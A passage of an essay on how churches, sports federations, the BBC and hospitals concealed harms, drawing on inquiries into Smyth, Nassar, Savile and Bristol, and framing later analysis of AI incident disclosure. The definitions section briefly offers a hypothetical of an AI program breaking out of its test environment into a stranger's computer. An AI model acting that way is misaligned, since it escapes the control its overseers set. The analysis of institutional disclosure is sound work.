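# Why protective institutions conceal harms, and what that predicts for AI incident disclosure

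## What does it mean for an institution to conceal a harm?

An institution conceals a harm when it knows or suspects that the harm has happened and keeps this from people who have a claim to know. Public inquiries have found concealment in churches, sports federations, broadcasters, hospitals and health departments, all of which people trusted to look after someone. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now ask for similar trust, telling the public that the technology could be dangerous and that they are taking care with it. Whether these companies will be open about harm done by their own systems is partly a question about AI, but also a much older one about how organisations behave.

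A protective institution is an organisation whose stated purpose includes the care or safety of the people it affects. It can qualify even if it does this badly, and care need not be its only purpose. A public broadcaster, for example, mainly makes programmes but also undertakes to protect the children it brings into its studios. People tend to expect more of such institutions than the legal minimum. In June 1990 the judge hearing claims over HIV-infected blood products wrote that a government providing medical care was "in a very different position to any commercial organisation" and that its duty to injured patients was partly moral. His letter appears in the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), the British account of how health service treatment infected tens of thousands of people with HIV and hepatitis.

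A cigarette company that hides a harm has an obvious motive, because it would lose customers by disclosing it. Concealment by a hospital is harder to explain, because it works against the hospital's stated purpose, often through staff who sincerely believe in that purpose. Disclosure is part of care because a patient who learns of an infection can seek treatment and avoid passing it to a partner, and a regulator who learns of it may be able to prevent the next one.

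Protective institutions may conceal harms because money and reputation outweigh their purpose. Or the purpose itself may contribute, because people who believe their institution does essential good can come to see harm to its reputation as harm to the people it serves. If only money and reputation drive concealment, sincere belief in the mission should make an institution more open, but if people use the mission to justify concealment, sincere belief could make it less open.

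### Where knowledge stops

Information about a harm can stop at several points before it leaves an institution. In a hypothetical hospital, for example, an infusion pump sometimes gives patients too large a dose.

The hospital may never compare the pump's logs with the patients' records. If staff have no reason to suspect the pump, this is only ignorance, and an institution that monitors carefully but still misses a harm isn't concealing it. If staff do suspect the pump and avoid checking, that is already concealment. The Infected Blood Inquiry found that British ministers in the 1980s decided, without any proper investigation, that nobody had done anything wrong over infected blood products.

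A nurse who notices an overdose, treats the patient and writes nothing down is concealing a harm. The motive for concealment can be kind. For example, doctors sometimes left HIV off death certificates because families feared the stigma, which made the certificates a poor guide to what was killing people.

Suppose the nurse does write a report, but it gets no further than the ward manager. Dame Janet Smith, a former judge, found a similar gap when the BBC asked her to examine sexual abuse by its presenter Jimmy Savile. Some junior and middle-ranking people knew of his conduct, but she found no evidence that the BBC knew "as a corporate body", according to *Savile and Hall*, a BBC news report on her findings.

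Senior managers may also know about the pump and tell neither the patients nor the regulator. Some British patients waited years to hear that NHS treatment had infected them. When outsiders ask questions, managers may give misleading answers, even if they aren't deliberately lying. British governments repeated for two decades that infected patients had received the best treatment available, but the officials who adopted the phrase knew of no fact-finding that supported it.

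When knowledge of a harm stops early, the institution doesn't need to stop it later. A hospital that never looks for a harm has no findings to lie about, and its press office can deny the harm in good faith. Early stops also leave less evidence, because investigators can compare a misleading statement with the files but will find almost no trace of a check that nobody made. Published findings therefore probably understate how often knowledge stops early.

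### Cover-up and drift

People usually picture concealment as a cover-up, in which somebody knows the truth and deliberately hides it. The Infected Blood Inquiry found one likely example in the destruction of government files on the screening of donated blood.

An institution can reach the same result by drift, without anyone deciding to hide anything. At the invented hospital, the nurse assumes that the ward manager has reported the overdose. The manager is waiting to hear from the pump's manufacturer, the hospital's lawyer advises against saying anything until the cause is clear, and the press officer reuses last month's statement. Each of them could defend what they did, but the patient still does not know about the overdose.

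The terms of reference for the infected blood inquiry asked whether there had been a "cover-up". Its chair preferred the phrase "hiding the truth", which he took to include half-truths and a lack of candour as well as deliberate concealment. He found that the truth had been hidden in this sense, but not by a handful of people plotting together. He blamed groupthink and an instinctive defensiveness, "to save face and to save expense".

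Another British investigation, the Daniel Morgan Independent Panel, used a narrower idea of concealment. It examined how the police had handled the unsolved 1987 murder of a private detective. According to Police Professional's *MPS accused of 'institutional corruption' over Daniel Morgan murder*, the panel held that "concealing or denying failings, for the sake of the organisation's public image" was a form of institutional corruption. That wording includes a motive, which suits a judgement about blame. The broader meaning puts an overworked clerk in the same category as a liar, but it is more useful for prediction because motives are hard to prove and the person who isn't told loses as much whatever the motive.

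One way to tell concealment from honest error is to see whether an institution changes its account after being corrected. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that Britain should have been screening blood for hepatitis C by March 1990. Ministers kept saying for years afterwards that screening could not have started before September 1991. Poor institutional memory might explain some of the repetition, but the Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that the Department of Health must have known the claim was untrue.

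### Three lags

Delay is easier to measure than motive, and it helps to distinguish three kinds. The detection lag is the time from a harmful event to when the institution first recognises it. The notification lag is the time from that recognition to when the institution tells the affected person or the relevant authority. The publication lag is the time from the same recognition to when the institution tells the public.

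Here are two invented hospitals with the same faulty pump.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pump gives an overdose | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Staff recognise the overdose | Day 100 | Day 10 |
| Hospital tells the patient and the regulator | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Hospital tells the public | Day 200 | Day 200 |
| Detection lag | 100 days | 10 days |
| Notification lag | 20 days | 110 days |
| Publication lag | 100 days | 190 days |

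Both patients wait 120 days to be told, but the two hospitals have different problems. Hospital A's long detection lag may reflect weak monitoring. The hospital could not disclose a harm it did not know about, although someone should still ask whether staff avoided looking. At Hospital B, someone knew about the harm for 110 days. Either a person chose to wait or the disclosure procedure failed, and better monitoring would not fix either problem.

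Some delay in disclosing a harm is reasonable. Staff need time to confirm that the harm is real, and the police may ask for silence during an investigation. Publication can also compromise a patient's privacy or reveal a software flaw that attackers could use until engineers fix it. These risks often justify a delay in telling the public but not in telling the victim.

It is hard to decide when an institution "recognises" a harm. If recognition starts only when the board hears, the weeks a report sat on a manager's desk count as detection time, and the institution seems not to have noticed a harm that it knew about and had not disclosed. It is fairer to start from when anyone working there first understood that a harm had probably occurred. Often the only known date is when management learned of it, so the true notification lag may be longer than the dates suggest. Whichever starting point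 is used, harms that never come to light have no dates at all, so the known cases probably make institutions look quicker than they are.

### What a public inquiry can establish

Much of the evidence about concealment comes from public inquiries. In Britain, a minister sets up a public inquiry to investigate events of public concern, and an independent chair runs it. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, an explainer from a London think tank, counted 63 inquiries launched across the United Kingdom since 2005, compared with 41 in the previous twenty years. Judges or former judges have chaired 64% of those launched since 1990. Other countries use different instruments, such as royal commissions in Australia and grand juries in the United States, which have their own powers and standards.

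An inquiry can examine an institution's conduct without deciding whether the accused person is guilty. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), which covered England and Wales, asked what institutions had known about allegations and how they had responded, but it did not set out to decide whether allegations against individuals were true (*The Report of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse*, 2022).

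Most British inquiries are now statutory, which means they have legal powers to obtain evidence. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the chair can order people to attend, question them on oath and require them to hand over documents. Anyone who refuses without reasonable excuse commits an offence, as does anyone who deliberately conceals or destroys a relevant document during the inquiry. The chair can also ask the High Court, or in Scotland the Court of Session, to enforce an order. But the chair cannot demand anything that a civil court could not, so an institution can usually keep its lawyers' advice private. The offence of concealing or destroying documents also doesn't cover anything done before the inquiry began.

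A commissioned review has none of these powers. An institution or a minister asks a retired judge, a barrister or a consultancy to investigate, and the reviewer relies on cooperation. Smith's review of the BBC was one. A lawyer for 168 of Savile's victims complained that her clients would always wonder whether they had the full picture.

It is debatable how much difference the power to compel evidence makes. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, people comply with the vast majority of informal requests, and the legal scholar Emma Ireton argues that fact-finding inquiries do not always need statutory powers. That is probably right when the institution wants to help, but it is harder to defend when the institution has something to hide. The Morgan panel, which could not compel evidence, criticised the Metropolitan Police for delaying and denying access to documents (Statewatch,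 2021). A government can change an inquiry's status partway through, as happened with IICSA, which began in 2014 without statutory powers and gained them in February 2015. A bill before Parliament in 2026, known as the Hillsborough Law, would oblige public bodies and officials to assist non-statutory inquiries set up by ministers. According to the Institute for Government, that duty would not extend to other organisations, so private companies would be exempt.

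The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. The 2005 Act sets no standard and bars inquiries from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, so each chair decides how sure to be. In the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Direction 1* (2021), Lord Brodie adopted the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil test, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely than not to be true. He remained free to express greater or lesser certainty where the evidence justified it. *Inquisitorial Justice in Action* (2021), by the barrister Fiona Scolding, describes the same flexibility among recent chairs, who may set out possibilities and likelihoods as well as firm findings. Commissioned reviewers can use the civil test too. Press Gazette quoted Smith using it to find that a witness had not told anyone in authority at the BBC what he saw in Savile's dressing room.

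The Infected Blood Inquiry examined the loss of three sets of government papers. The Department of Health's own auditors had blamed the destruction of the screening files on a bad decision, most likely by an inexperienced member of staff. The inquiry found that the auditors had not interviewed everyone they should have, and concluded that someone had, more likely than not, authorised the destruction because of what the files contained about delays in screening. It thought it possible but not probable that the same person was behind the loss of papers from the earlier HIV litigation. It found too little evidence of impropriety to conclude that anyone had destroyed the third set, a former minister's private office papers, because of their contents.

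A finding of concealment is therefore a judgement of probability, and the person named in it has not been through a trial. It is still much more than an accusation, because inquiries must send warning letters to people they may criticise, who can respond before the report comes out.

### AI incidents and safety-branded developers

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm or crosses a boundary set for the system. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines the term more narrowly, using "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. If an AI program breaks out of its test environment and enters a stranger's computer without damaging anything, that is an incident under the wider definition. It is also a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not.

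A safety-branded developer is an AI company that presents safety as a central reason for its existence or a reason to trust it. Anthropic is the clearest case, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind also appeal to safety when they ask for the public's trust. Meta and xAI rely on safety less in their public case, which makes them a useful comparison. The label describes how a company presents itself, so a company can fit it without being any safer than its rivals.

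## What did inquiries find in churches and sports bodies?

Churches and sports federations have decades of incidents to examine, while AI developers have only a few years, and investigators have read much of what church and sports officials wrote in private. The cases here concern the abuse of children and young people. In nearly all of them, somebody in authority knew enough to act long before the public learned of the abuse.

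### The Church of England

IICSA's *The Anglican Church Investigation Report* (2020) states that courts convicted 390 clergy and other people in positions of trust in the Church of England of sexually abusing children between the 1940s and 2018. This figure leaves out abusers who died before trial or were never reported. In 2018, the Church received 449 reports of concern about recent abuse, more than half of them about church officers, though a report does not establish that abuse occurred.

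The inquiry examined the case of Peter Ball, a bishop in the diocese of Chichester and later Bishop of Gloucester. In 1993 he received a police caution for gross indecency, after which no senior Church leader could claim not to know of his offending. George Carey, then Archbishop of Canterbury, did not discipline him. In 2015 Ball pleaded guilty to further offences and admitted that he had used his position to offend against 17 teenagers and young men. One victim, Neil Todd, had already taken his own life.

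IICSA found that Carey had shown Ball compassion that he did not show the victims, and that the Church had treated Ball's behaviour as trivial. The Archbishops' Council, part of the Church's national leadership, accepted that the Church had displayed "moral cowardice".

Other findings concern how the Church responded to allegations that no court ever tested. Over many years, several people accused Robert Waddington, a former Dean of Manchester who died in 2007. The Church let him go on taking services because he was old and frail, apparently without asking whether children were at risk. It should have asked, whether or not he was guilty.

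Over 50 years, courts convicted 20 people connected to the diocese of Chichester, four of them clergymen. IICSA described secrecy, prevarication and a habit of not reporting alleged crimes. The diocese held internal reviews, but its leaders used them to fight each other, and the reviews had no effect until the Archbishop of Canterbury ordered a formal inspection in 2011.

IICSA gave several reasons for the Church's conduct. Churchgoers deferred to priests and saw their moral authority as beyond reproach, people found sex hard to discuss, and the Church often gave more support to the accused than to the accuser. The Church also put its reputation ahead of children's wellbeing, which IICSA believed contradicted the Church's mission. Until at least 2015, the Church spent too little on safeguarding, its term for protecting children and vulnerable adults, and senior clergy could ignore safeguarding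 specialists' advice if they disliked it.

In 2009, the Church of England completed the Past Cases Review, a search of old files that tried to count its past failures. But dioceses had trouble finding files and reported what they found inconsistently, and IICSA concluded that the review gave an inaccurate impression of the scale of the problem. A bishop who relied on it could have understated the abuse in good faith. In its response to the inquiry, the Church of England (2020) expressed "our shame".

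### John Smyth

John Smyth was a barrister and a Church of England Reader, a lay person licensed to preach and lead some services. In the 1970s and early 1980s he volunteered at evangelical holiday camps and abused boys who attended them. The Church later commissioned Keith Makin, a former director of social services, to find out who had known. Makin found that Smyth had abused about 30 boys and young men in Britain and 85 in Africa, as Melley reported in *Report finds Church of England covered up 'horrific' abuse at summer camps* (2024).

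In 1982 a clergyman, Mark Ruston, wrote a report on John Smyth's abuse which recorded that crimes had been committed, and a small group of people received it. According to the *Makin Review*, the recipients "participated in an active cover-up" to keep the report from coming to light. Smyth then moved abroad with the full knowledge of church officials, according to *C of E covered up attacks by serial abuser John Smyth* (Sherwood, 2024). He settled first in Zimbabwe and later in South Africa. About three quarters of the victims Makin counted were in Africa, so most of the known harm came after the Ruston report.

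Church Times' *Conservative Evangelicals reckon with legacy of Smyth's abuse and its cover up* (2024) quotes Makin's suggestion that the group had acted partly to "protect the wider reputation of Conservative Evangelicalism". David Fletcher, one of the clergymen who knew of the abuse, told Makin he had thought publicity would do immense damage to the work of God. Makin concluded that the reasons people gave for the cover-up were not legitimate.

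A second group learned of the abuse in 2013. Makin found that from then on the Church knew "at the highest level" but failed to refer the case to the police or to the authorities in South Africa, according to Church Times' *'Prolific, brutal and horrific'* (2024). The public found out in 2017 from a Channel 4 News investigation. Smyth died in 2018 without standing trial.

Justin Welby, who was Archbishop of Canterbury in 2013, said in his resignation statement, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that he was told that year that the police had been notified, and that he wrongly believed "an appropriate resolution would follow". He nonetheless took personal and institutional responsibility for the years from 2013 to 2024. Makin thought it "unlikely" that Welby had known nothing of concerns about Smyth. This judgement is weaker than Makin's finding about 1982, which is supported by a document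 and a list of the people who received it.

The Church apologised for not putting victims' needs first in its responses in 2013 and 2017. In June 2026 it published its final report on the review, confirming it would accept all 27 of Makin's recommendations, according to Thinking Anglicans' *Final report published on response to Makin recommendations* (2026).

### Moving offenders on

Smyth left voluntarily, but Roman Catholic institutions repeatedly moved suspected abusers. Between 1970 and 2015, the Church in England and Wales received more than 3,000 complaints of child sexual abuse against more than 900 people connected to it, according to IICSA. Prosecutors brought 177 cases and won 133 convictions. Most of the complaints therefore remain allegations, though IICSA thought the true scale of abuse was probably much greater.

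Ampleforth and Downside are Benedictine abbeys that ran well-known boarding schools. Ten people connected to them, mostly monks, received convictions or cautions for offences involving sexual activity with children or pornography. Several times, an abbot who suspected a monk confined him to the abbey or sent him to another parish instead of calling the police. People at the new parish who did not know why he had been moved had no reason to keep children away from him. IICSA found that for much of the period the overriding concern was to avoid contact with the police or the local authority, however serious the alleged abuse. Senior monks later admitted bad judgement and expressed regret.

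At St Benedict's School in Ealing, knowledge of the abuse was much more widespread. Many teachers and monks seemed to know, boys and staff gossiped about it, and parents complained, yet the school did nothing. On the rare occasions when information reached the authorities, they took little action either.

A Pennsylvania grand jury described transfers on a much larger scale in its 2018 report on six of the state's eight Catholic dioceses. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence and can compel people to hand over documents, but does not have to hear the other side. This one obtained about half a million pages of internal church records, from which it identified more than 300 priests as abusers and more than 1,000 child victims. It believed the real number of victims was in the thousands.

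The records showed that bishops and their staff described assaults in euphemisms, let untrained clergy question their own colleagues and told parishioners that a removed priest was on sick leave. If a community found out about a priest's abuse, his bishop might move him to a parish where nobody knew. Dioceses kept many of the complaints in a secret archive that church law requires, to which only the bishop has the key.

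Some of the clergy named in the Pennsylvania grand jury report argued that they had never had a fair chance to answer, and in December 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled that 11 names must stay blacked out permanently. In *The PA Grand-Jury Report*, the Catholic journalist Peter Steinfels (2019) argued that the grand jury's claim that church leaders had brushed aside all victims was grossly misleading. He pointed out that the dioceses' responses had varied and had improved a great deal after the American bishops adopted stricter rules in 2002. Steinfels was probably right that the grand jury's introduction claimed too much, but his criticism does little to weaken the evidence about individual transfers, because that evidence comes from the dioceses' own files.

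### Larry Nassar and USA Gymnastics

The Nassar case is unusual because investigators could trace who knew about the abuse, and when, almost day by day. Larry Nassar was the doctor to the American women's gymnastics team, and he also worked at Michigan State University, the Twistars gymnastics club and a high school. *The Constellation of Factors Underlying Larry Nassar's Abuse of Athletes* (McPhee and Dowden, 2018) reports that he sexually abused well over 400 children and young adults between the early 1990s and 2016, mostly while pretending to treat them.

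The US Olympic Committee hired McPhee and Dowden, two former federal prosecutors at the law firm Ropes & Gray, and agreed not to direct their work. They interviewed more than 100 people but could not compel anyone to talk. Nassar's victims declined to speak to them because they doubted the investigators' independence, and the FBI refused to hand over documents. Three years later, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made much of the FBI's role public in *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Allegations* (2021).

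Complaints about Nassar in 2004 and 2014 had led to investigations that did not stop him. USA Gymnastics, the sport's national federation, received its first clear warning on 17 June 2015, when a coach phoned Rhonda Faehn, a senior vice-president. The coach had overheard a young gymnast describing how Nassar had touched her while treating a knee injury. The coach also named two more gymnasts who might have had similar experiences. Faehn immediately told the chief executive, Steve Penny.

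Faehn recalled that Penny promised to notify the proper authorities. Penny did not remember saying so, and told McPhee and Dowden that the question never came up because nobody was describing abuse. Faehn's notes from the time support her account. Penny contacted the federation's lawyers instead of the police, and on 3 July the federation hired a workplace investigator to interview the gymnasts.

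Penny told three board members in late June, but not the full board. The three agreed with him that Nassar should stay away from athletes during the investigation, but the federation did not tell Nassar this until 22 July. On 11 July Penny emailed himself a list of thoughts that included "Contact the FBI". He later said he could not recall what he had meant. About two weeks after that email, another gymnast gave an account to the investigator. The investigator considered it an unambiguous claim of sexual abuse and advised the federation to notify law enforcement at once. The federation contacted the FBI on 27 July, 40 days after the coach's call.

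The gymnast was a minor, and the police were better placed than the federation to ask questions. The federation could argue that it needed those weeks to find out whether it was dealing with abuse or an uncomfortable medical procedure, which might justify asking a few. USA Gymnastics did go to law enforcement, and went again when nothing happened, but its treatment of everyone else is much harder to defend.

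On 22 July, USA Gymnastics' lawyers and Nassar agreed to explain his absence from a competition by falsely saying he was ill. For the next competition, he chose to blame the finances of his medical practice. In early September, Nassar's lawyer wrote that he would no longer honour the federation's request to provide "false excuses". Nassar announced his retirement a few days later, and the federation let him present it as the natural end of a long career.

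Because Penny had told so few people, the rest of the staff kept trusting Nassar. In February 2016 an employee invited him to speak at a training event about sports injuries, and the federation took more than two weeks to withdraw the invitation. In September 2016 he was still on a list of recommendations for parents on the federation's website. The employee who ran the list removed his name the morning after the press exposed him, and wrote to her managers that she might have sent a child "in harm's way". The federation never warned the university, the club or the high school.

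McPhee and Dowden concluded that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee tried to protect their institutional interests and control the flow of information. On 30 July 2015, for example, Penny told the FBI that the federation's biggest concern was "how we contain him from sending shockwaves through the community". USA Gymnastics promoted itself as a leader in protecting athletes, and McPhee and Dowden accepted that some of its efforts were well meant. But they found that when people reported specific coaches, the federation made them meet procedural requirements that delayed or blocked action.

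Penny passed the information to the US Olympic Committee's chief executive, Scott Blackmun, on 25 July 2015, and gave some details to its head of sport performance, Alan Ashley. Neither man told the committee's child protection staff. Blackmun at first said he had set up an internal review in response, but accepted that he had been mistaken when investigators found no trace of it. McPhee and Dowden found that both men had deleted the one email from Penny that named Nassar, although a forensics firm could not say for certain how or when it was deleted. The committee fired Ashley after the report came out, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Blackmun had already resigned.

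### The FBI's part in the delay

USA Gymnastics officials met FBI agents in Indianapolis on 28 July 2015 and told them that three gymnasts were available for interview. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the agents interviewed one of them by telephone five weeks later. They did not open a case or formally record the meeting. They doubted that Nassar had committed a federal crime, but they did not alert state or local police, who might have had the power to charge him. In early September the head of the office, Jay Abbott, told Penny that the FBI had passed the results to its colleagues in Michigan, but the inspector general's office found no evidence that it had.

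Nothing happened for the next eight months. In May 2016 USA Gymnastics reported the allegations again, this time to the FBI in Los Angeles. Agents there took them seriously and interviewed several victims, but they too failed to tell local police promptly. People outside these institutions got the case moving. In August a former gymnast went to the Michigan State University police, and on 12 September 2016 the *Indianapolis Star* published accusations by two former gymnasts. Police searched Nassar's home eight days later.

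The *Indianapolis Star* article appeared 453 days after the coach's call. McPhee and Dowden found that Nassar had abused "dozens" of girls and young women in the meantime. The inspector general's office put the number at about 70 or more between July 2015 and August or September 2016, based on allegations in civil court documents rather than its own findings. That number includes many athletes whose abuse began before the FBI heard about Nassar and continued afterward. But all of the abuse in that period took place after senior officials knew enough to warn people.

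The FBI and USA Gymnastics disagree about who was responsible for the silence. Two FBI supervisors told the inspector general's office that they or their colleagues had twice instructed Penny to contact local police. Penny and the chair of the federation's board denied it, and the federation's summary of the meeting mentions no such instruction. The FBI had no formal record to settle the matter. USA Gymnastics said it had kept quiet at the FBI's request. The FBI may well have asked for discretion, but that cannot explain the first cover story, because the federation's lawyers agreed it with Nassar five days before anyone contacted the FBI.

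After reporters asked about the delay, both organisations gave misleading accounts. USA Gymnastics announced in September 2016 that Penny had notified law enforcement "immediately after learning of athlete concerns". An FBI supervisor in Indianapolis wrote up the telephone interview in February 2017, 17 months late, and the inspector general's office found that he had included materially false information. After retiring, Abbott told a reporter there had been no delay. He had also discussed a job at the US Olympic Committee with Penny while the Nassar case was open. The inspector general's office found that this broke the FBI's conflict-of-interest policy and that Abbott had made false statements about it. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Abbott or the supervisor.

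Balsamo and Tucker reported in *Watchdog* (2021) that the FBI called the conduct "inexcusable and a discredit" to the bureau. USA Gymnastics acknowledged that it was among the organisations that had let the survivors down.

McPhee and Dowden also reported that in November 2016, Texas state investigators arrived without a warrant at the ranch where the national team trained and said they would return with one. Penny ordered a manager to collect everything there that mentioned Nassar, along with the gymnasts' medical forms, and bring it all to Indianapolis herself. She bought a large suitcase to carry it. USA Gymnastics later gave McPhee and Dowden what it said were all the documents from the ranch, but none mentioned Nassar. A Texas grand jury charged Penny with tampering with evidence. He pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2022.

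### British Gymnastics

After gymnasts in Britain began speaking publicly about mistreatment in 2020, two public funding bodies, UK Sport and Sport England, commissioned the barrister Anne Whyte to investigate. *The Whyte Review* (2022) covered the years from 2008 to 2020 and drew on more than 400 submissions. Over 40% of them described physical abuse by coaches, such as making children train on injuries or denying them food, water or the toilet. More than half described emotional abuse.

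These percentages do not show how common abuse was in British gymnastics, because people with bad experiences had more reason to write in. Whyte did not rule on individual allegations, but she found that the federation, British Gymnastics, had not put gymnasts' welfare at the centre of its culture and had handled complaints badly. This is a different failing from Penny's, because a federation that handles complaints badly may never put together what its members have told it. British Gymnastics apologised and accepted all 17 of Whyte's recommendations.

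### Secrecy clauses

Victims could still expose an abuser whom an institution had hidden with a transfer or a cover story, so some institutions paid victims to sign confidentiality agreements. The Pennsylvania grand jury found a number of these agreements in the dioceses' files, some decades old. It took no position on whether they were proper in civil settlements, but recommended a law making clear that they could never stop a victim from talking to the police. The American bishops had already restricted the practice in 2002, allowing new agreements only for serious reasons that the victim raised.

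In December 2016, USA Gymnastics settled a claim by a gymnast whom Larry Nassar had abused for years, on condition that she sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to McPhee and Dowden, the agreement purported to stop her from speaking publicly about both the abuse and the terms of the settlement. She could discuss them only with her parents, healthcare providers, accountants and lawyers. Many other youth organisations had given up such clauses about ten years earlier.

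By that time the press had exposed Nassar and the police had arrested him, so the agreement could do little to protect him, but it could still keep the public from hearing what she knew about the federation's role. The public learned of the agreement only because she challenged it in court a year later. In February 2018 USA Gymnastics told a Senate subcommittee that it had "not used NDAs in conjunction with any investigation". This may have been literally true, since the agreement had settled her claim against the federation. But the federation had also sought silence without a contract during its internal investigation in 2015, when Penny told the coach, the gymnasts and their parents not to discuss Nassar with anyone else.

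## What did inquiries find in broadcasters and hospitals?

The chief executive of USA Gymnastics heard about Larry Nassar on the day of the first clear warning. Dame Janet Smith found no evidence that knowledge of Jimmy Savile's abuse reached anyone as senior at the BBC, though he abused people in connection with his work there for more than 40 years. In hospitals, the problem often starts earlier, because doctors can know that a patient has died and still disagree about whether anyone did harm.

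### Savile at the BBC

Savile presented *Top of the Pops*, a weekly music show with a young studio audience, and *Jim'll Fix It*, which granted children's wishes. Smith found that he had sexually abused at least 72 people in connection with his BBC work between 1959 and 2006. He raped eight of them, the youngest aged 10, according to BBC News' *Jimmy Savile and the BBC*. The Independent reported that he abused 44 of the victims in the 1970s, and that 19 cases involved *Top of the Pops* and 17 involved *Jim'll Fix It*. Savile died in October 2011 without facing trial.

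Besides the junior and middle-ranking staff who knew what he was doing, many more had heard rumours. Smith was told this by 117 witnesses, though she pointed out, in remarks reported by The Courier, that 180 others had heard none. Rumours about a star are reason enough to ask questions, even if they are a poor basis for an accusation.

Smith described a culture of "reverence and fear" towards celebrities at the BBC. ITV News' *Society owes Savile and Hall's victims a 'great debt'* (2016) reports that one employee who complained about Savile was told, "Keep your mouth shut, he is ..." Many staff worked on short contracts and expected that a complaint would end their own careers before it affected his. Departments competed with one another and kept their problems to themselves, and women who objected to sexual harassment could not rely on their male managers to listen. Tony Hall, the BBC's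 director-general when the review came out, said that the organisation had been "too hierarchical and too self-absorbed" to act on what individuals had heard, according to Newshub (2016).

Managers followed up the rumours in 1973. Douglas Muggeridge, who ran two of the BBC's national radio stations, asked a colleague to question Savile about them. Savile denied everything, and the colleague believed him. Muggeridge also asked a press officer to find out whether the newspapers had a story. Neither step involved speaking to anyone Savile might have abused.

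Smith concluded that the BBC "as a corporate body" did not know about Savile's abuse, but she counted the BBC as knowing only if someone senior enough knew. She found no evidence that anyone that senior did, which is weaker than finding that no senior manager knew. Some of the managers concerned had died by the time she started work, and she could not compel the others to give evidence, as a victims' lawyer complained in The Week's *Jimmy Savile report*.

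A victim might reasonably wonder why the rank of the person who knew should matter. Even if no director-general knew, the notification lag ran for decades when counted from the first employee who understood.

### The dropped *Newsnight* investigation

Within weeks of Savile's death, two journalists on *Newsnight*, a BBC current affairs programme, had testimony that he had abused girls at a residential school. Their editor, Peter Rippon, dropped the investigation in December 2011. The BBC broadcast tributes to Savile that Christmas, and the public heard the allegations in October 2012, when ITV, a rival channel, aired a documentary about them. It looked to many people as if the BBC had suppressed the truth to protect its Christmas schedule.

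The BBC asked Nick Pollard, a former head of Sky News, to investigate. He found no cover-up and concluded that Rippon's decision was "flawed" but made in "good faith", and not because of inappropriate pressure from managers (Pugh, 2012, *Pollard Review*). He also rejected the claim that the BBC had dropped the story to protect the tribute programmes (BBC News, *BBC criticised for Newsnight axed Jimmy Savile report*).

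The police had investigated Savile some years earlier, but prosecutors had not charged him. Rippon thought the story depended on showing that prosecutors had let Savile off because of his age, and he lost faith in it when it emerged that they had cited a lack of evidence. In one email he wrote that the programme's sources so far were "just the women" and a second-hand briefing. Pollard thought the journalists had the story right. It seems that Rippon could have dropped it without a corrupt motive, because he gave the word of several women less weight than the inaction of an official body.

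Helen Boaden, the head of BBC News, mentioned a possible Savile item at an industry lunch to George Entwistle, then in charge of BBC television. According to openDemocracy, she spoke indirectly, and he did not ask for details because he did not want to seem to interfere with BBC journalism. The rule against such interference is a good one because it keeps executives from pressuring reporters, but here it gave Entwistle a respectable reason not to find out more. openDemocracy complained that Pollard never explored why Boaden did not email or phone him instead.

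Pollard found evidence that people in BBC television already had doubts about Savile. HuffPost UK quotes a 2010 email to Entwistle from a BBC executive who felt "queasy" about preparing Savile's obituary, having seen "the real truth". Pollard concluded from this and similar messages that there was "knowledge, not just rumour" about the unsavoury side of Savile's character, though the email does not prove that Entwistle took it in.

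Rippon later explained his decision in a misleading blog post, published in October 2012. Among other errors, it implied that the police already knew everything the women had told *Newsnight*. The BBC relied on that account for about three weeks before correcting it. The trade website Journalism.co.uk reported the consequences in *BBC 'thrown into disarray' by Newsnight blog errors*.

Pollard's judgement on motive deserves weight because he had the internal emails as well as people's own explanations. That judgement rules out the worst version of events. But viewers still waited about ten months for information the BBC's own reporters had gathered, and then got it from a competitor.

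### Harm that looks like ordinary medicine

Savile also had free access to several hospitals. An NHS investigation published in 2015 counted 60 victims at Stoke Mandeville, where he raised money and had his own room. It found that people had made ten complaints about him at the time, none of which led to action. Those failures closely resemble the BBC's.

Most hospital harm is different because it arises from the ordinary work of people trying to help. Patients arrive already ill, some die whatever anyone does, and nearly every treatment has risks that doctors describe in advance. A death on the operating table may be a mistake, a known complication or bad luck, and often nobody can tell which from a single case.

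Suppose one child in ten dies after a certain heart operation in an average unit, but the risk in another unit is one in five. If four children die in the dangerous unit's first 20 operations, its surgeons can honestly call it a bad run, because an average unit would have at least four deaths about 13% of the time by chance. After 20 deaths in 100 operations they no longer can, because an average unit would have at least 20 deaths only about once in 500 times. Even then, a surgeon can truthfully tell each family that the operation carried a known risk.

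A harm in a hospital may be visible only in the hospital's totals, which the family has never seen. A bishop who moved a priest to a new parish usually had some idea what he was hiding, but a hospital can keep a harm from patients without recognizing it, either by not adding up the deaths or by putting each one in a category that requires no further explanation. Nassar exploited the same difficulty in telling harm from medical care when he passed off abuse as treatment.

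### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

Something very similar happened at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The public inquiry into its children's heart surgery, chaired by the lawyer Ian Kennedy, reported in 2001. It estimated that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. About a third of the children who had open-heart surgery there received less than adequate care.

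Kennedy wrote that Bristol was "awash with data", and that there had been enough since the late 1980s to raise questions about its death rates. The surgeons thought that their patients were sicker than other units' patients, that the numbers were too small to mean much, and that results would improve with practice. Each of these explanations could have been true, which made it easy to put off acting for another year.

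Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and later gathered his own figures with a colleague. The senior surgeon resented the criticism, and the chief executive considered clinical results a matter for clinicians. Bolsin eventually moved to Australia. Kennedy described a "club culture" in which a few people held too much power and outsiders struggled to be heard.

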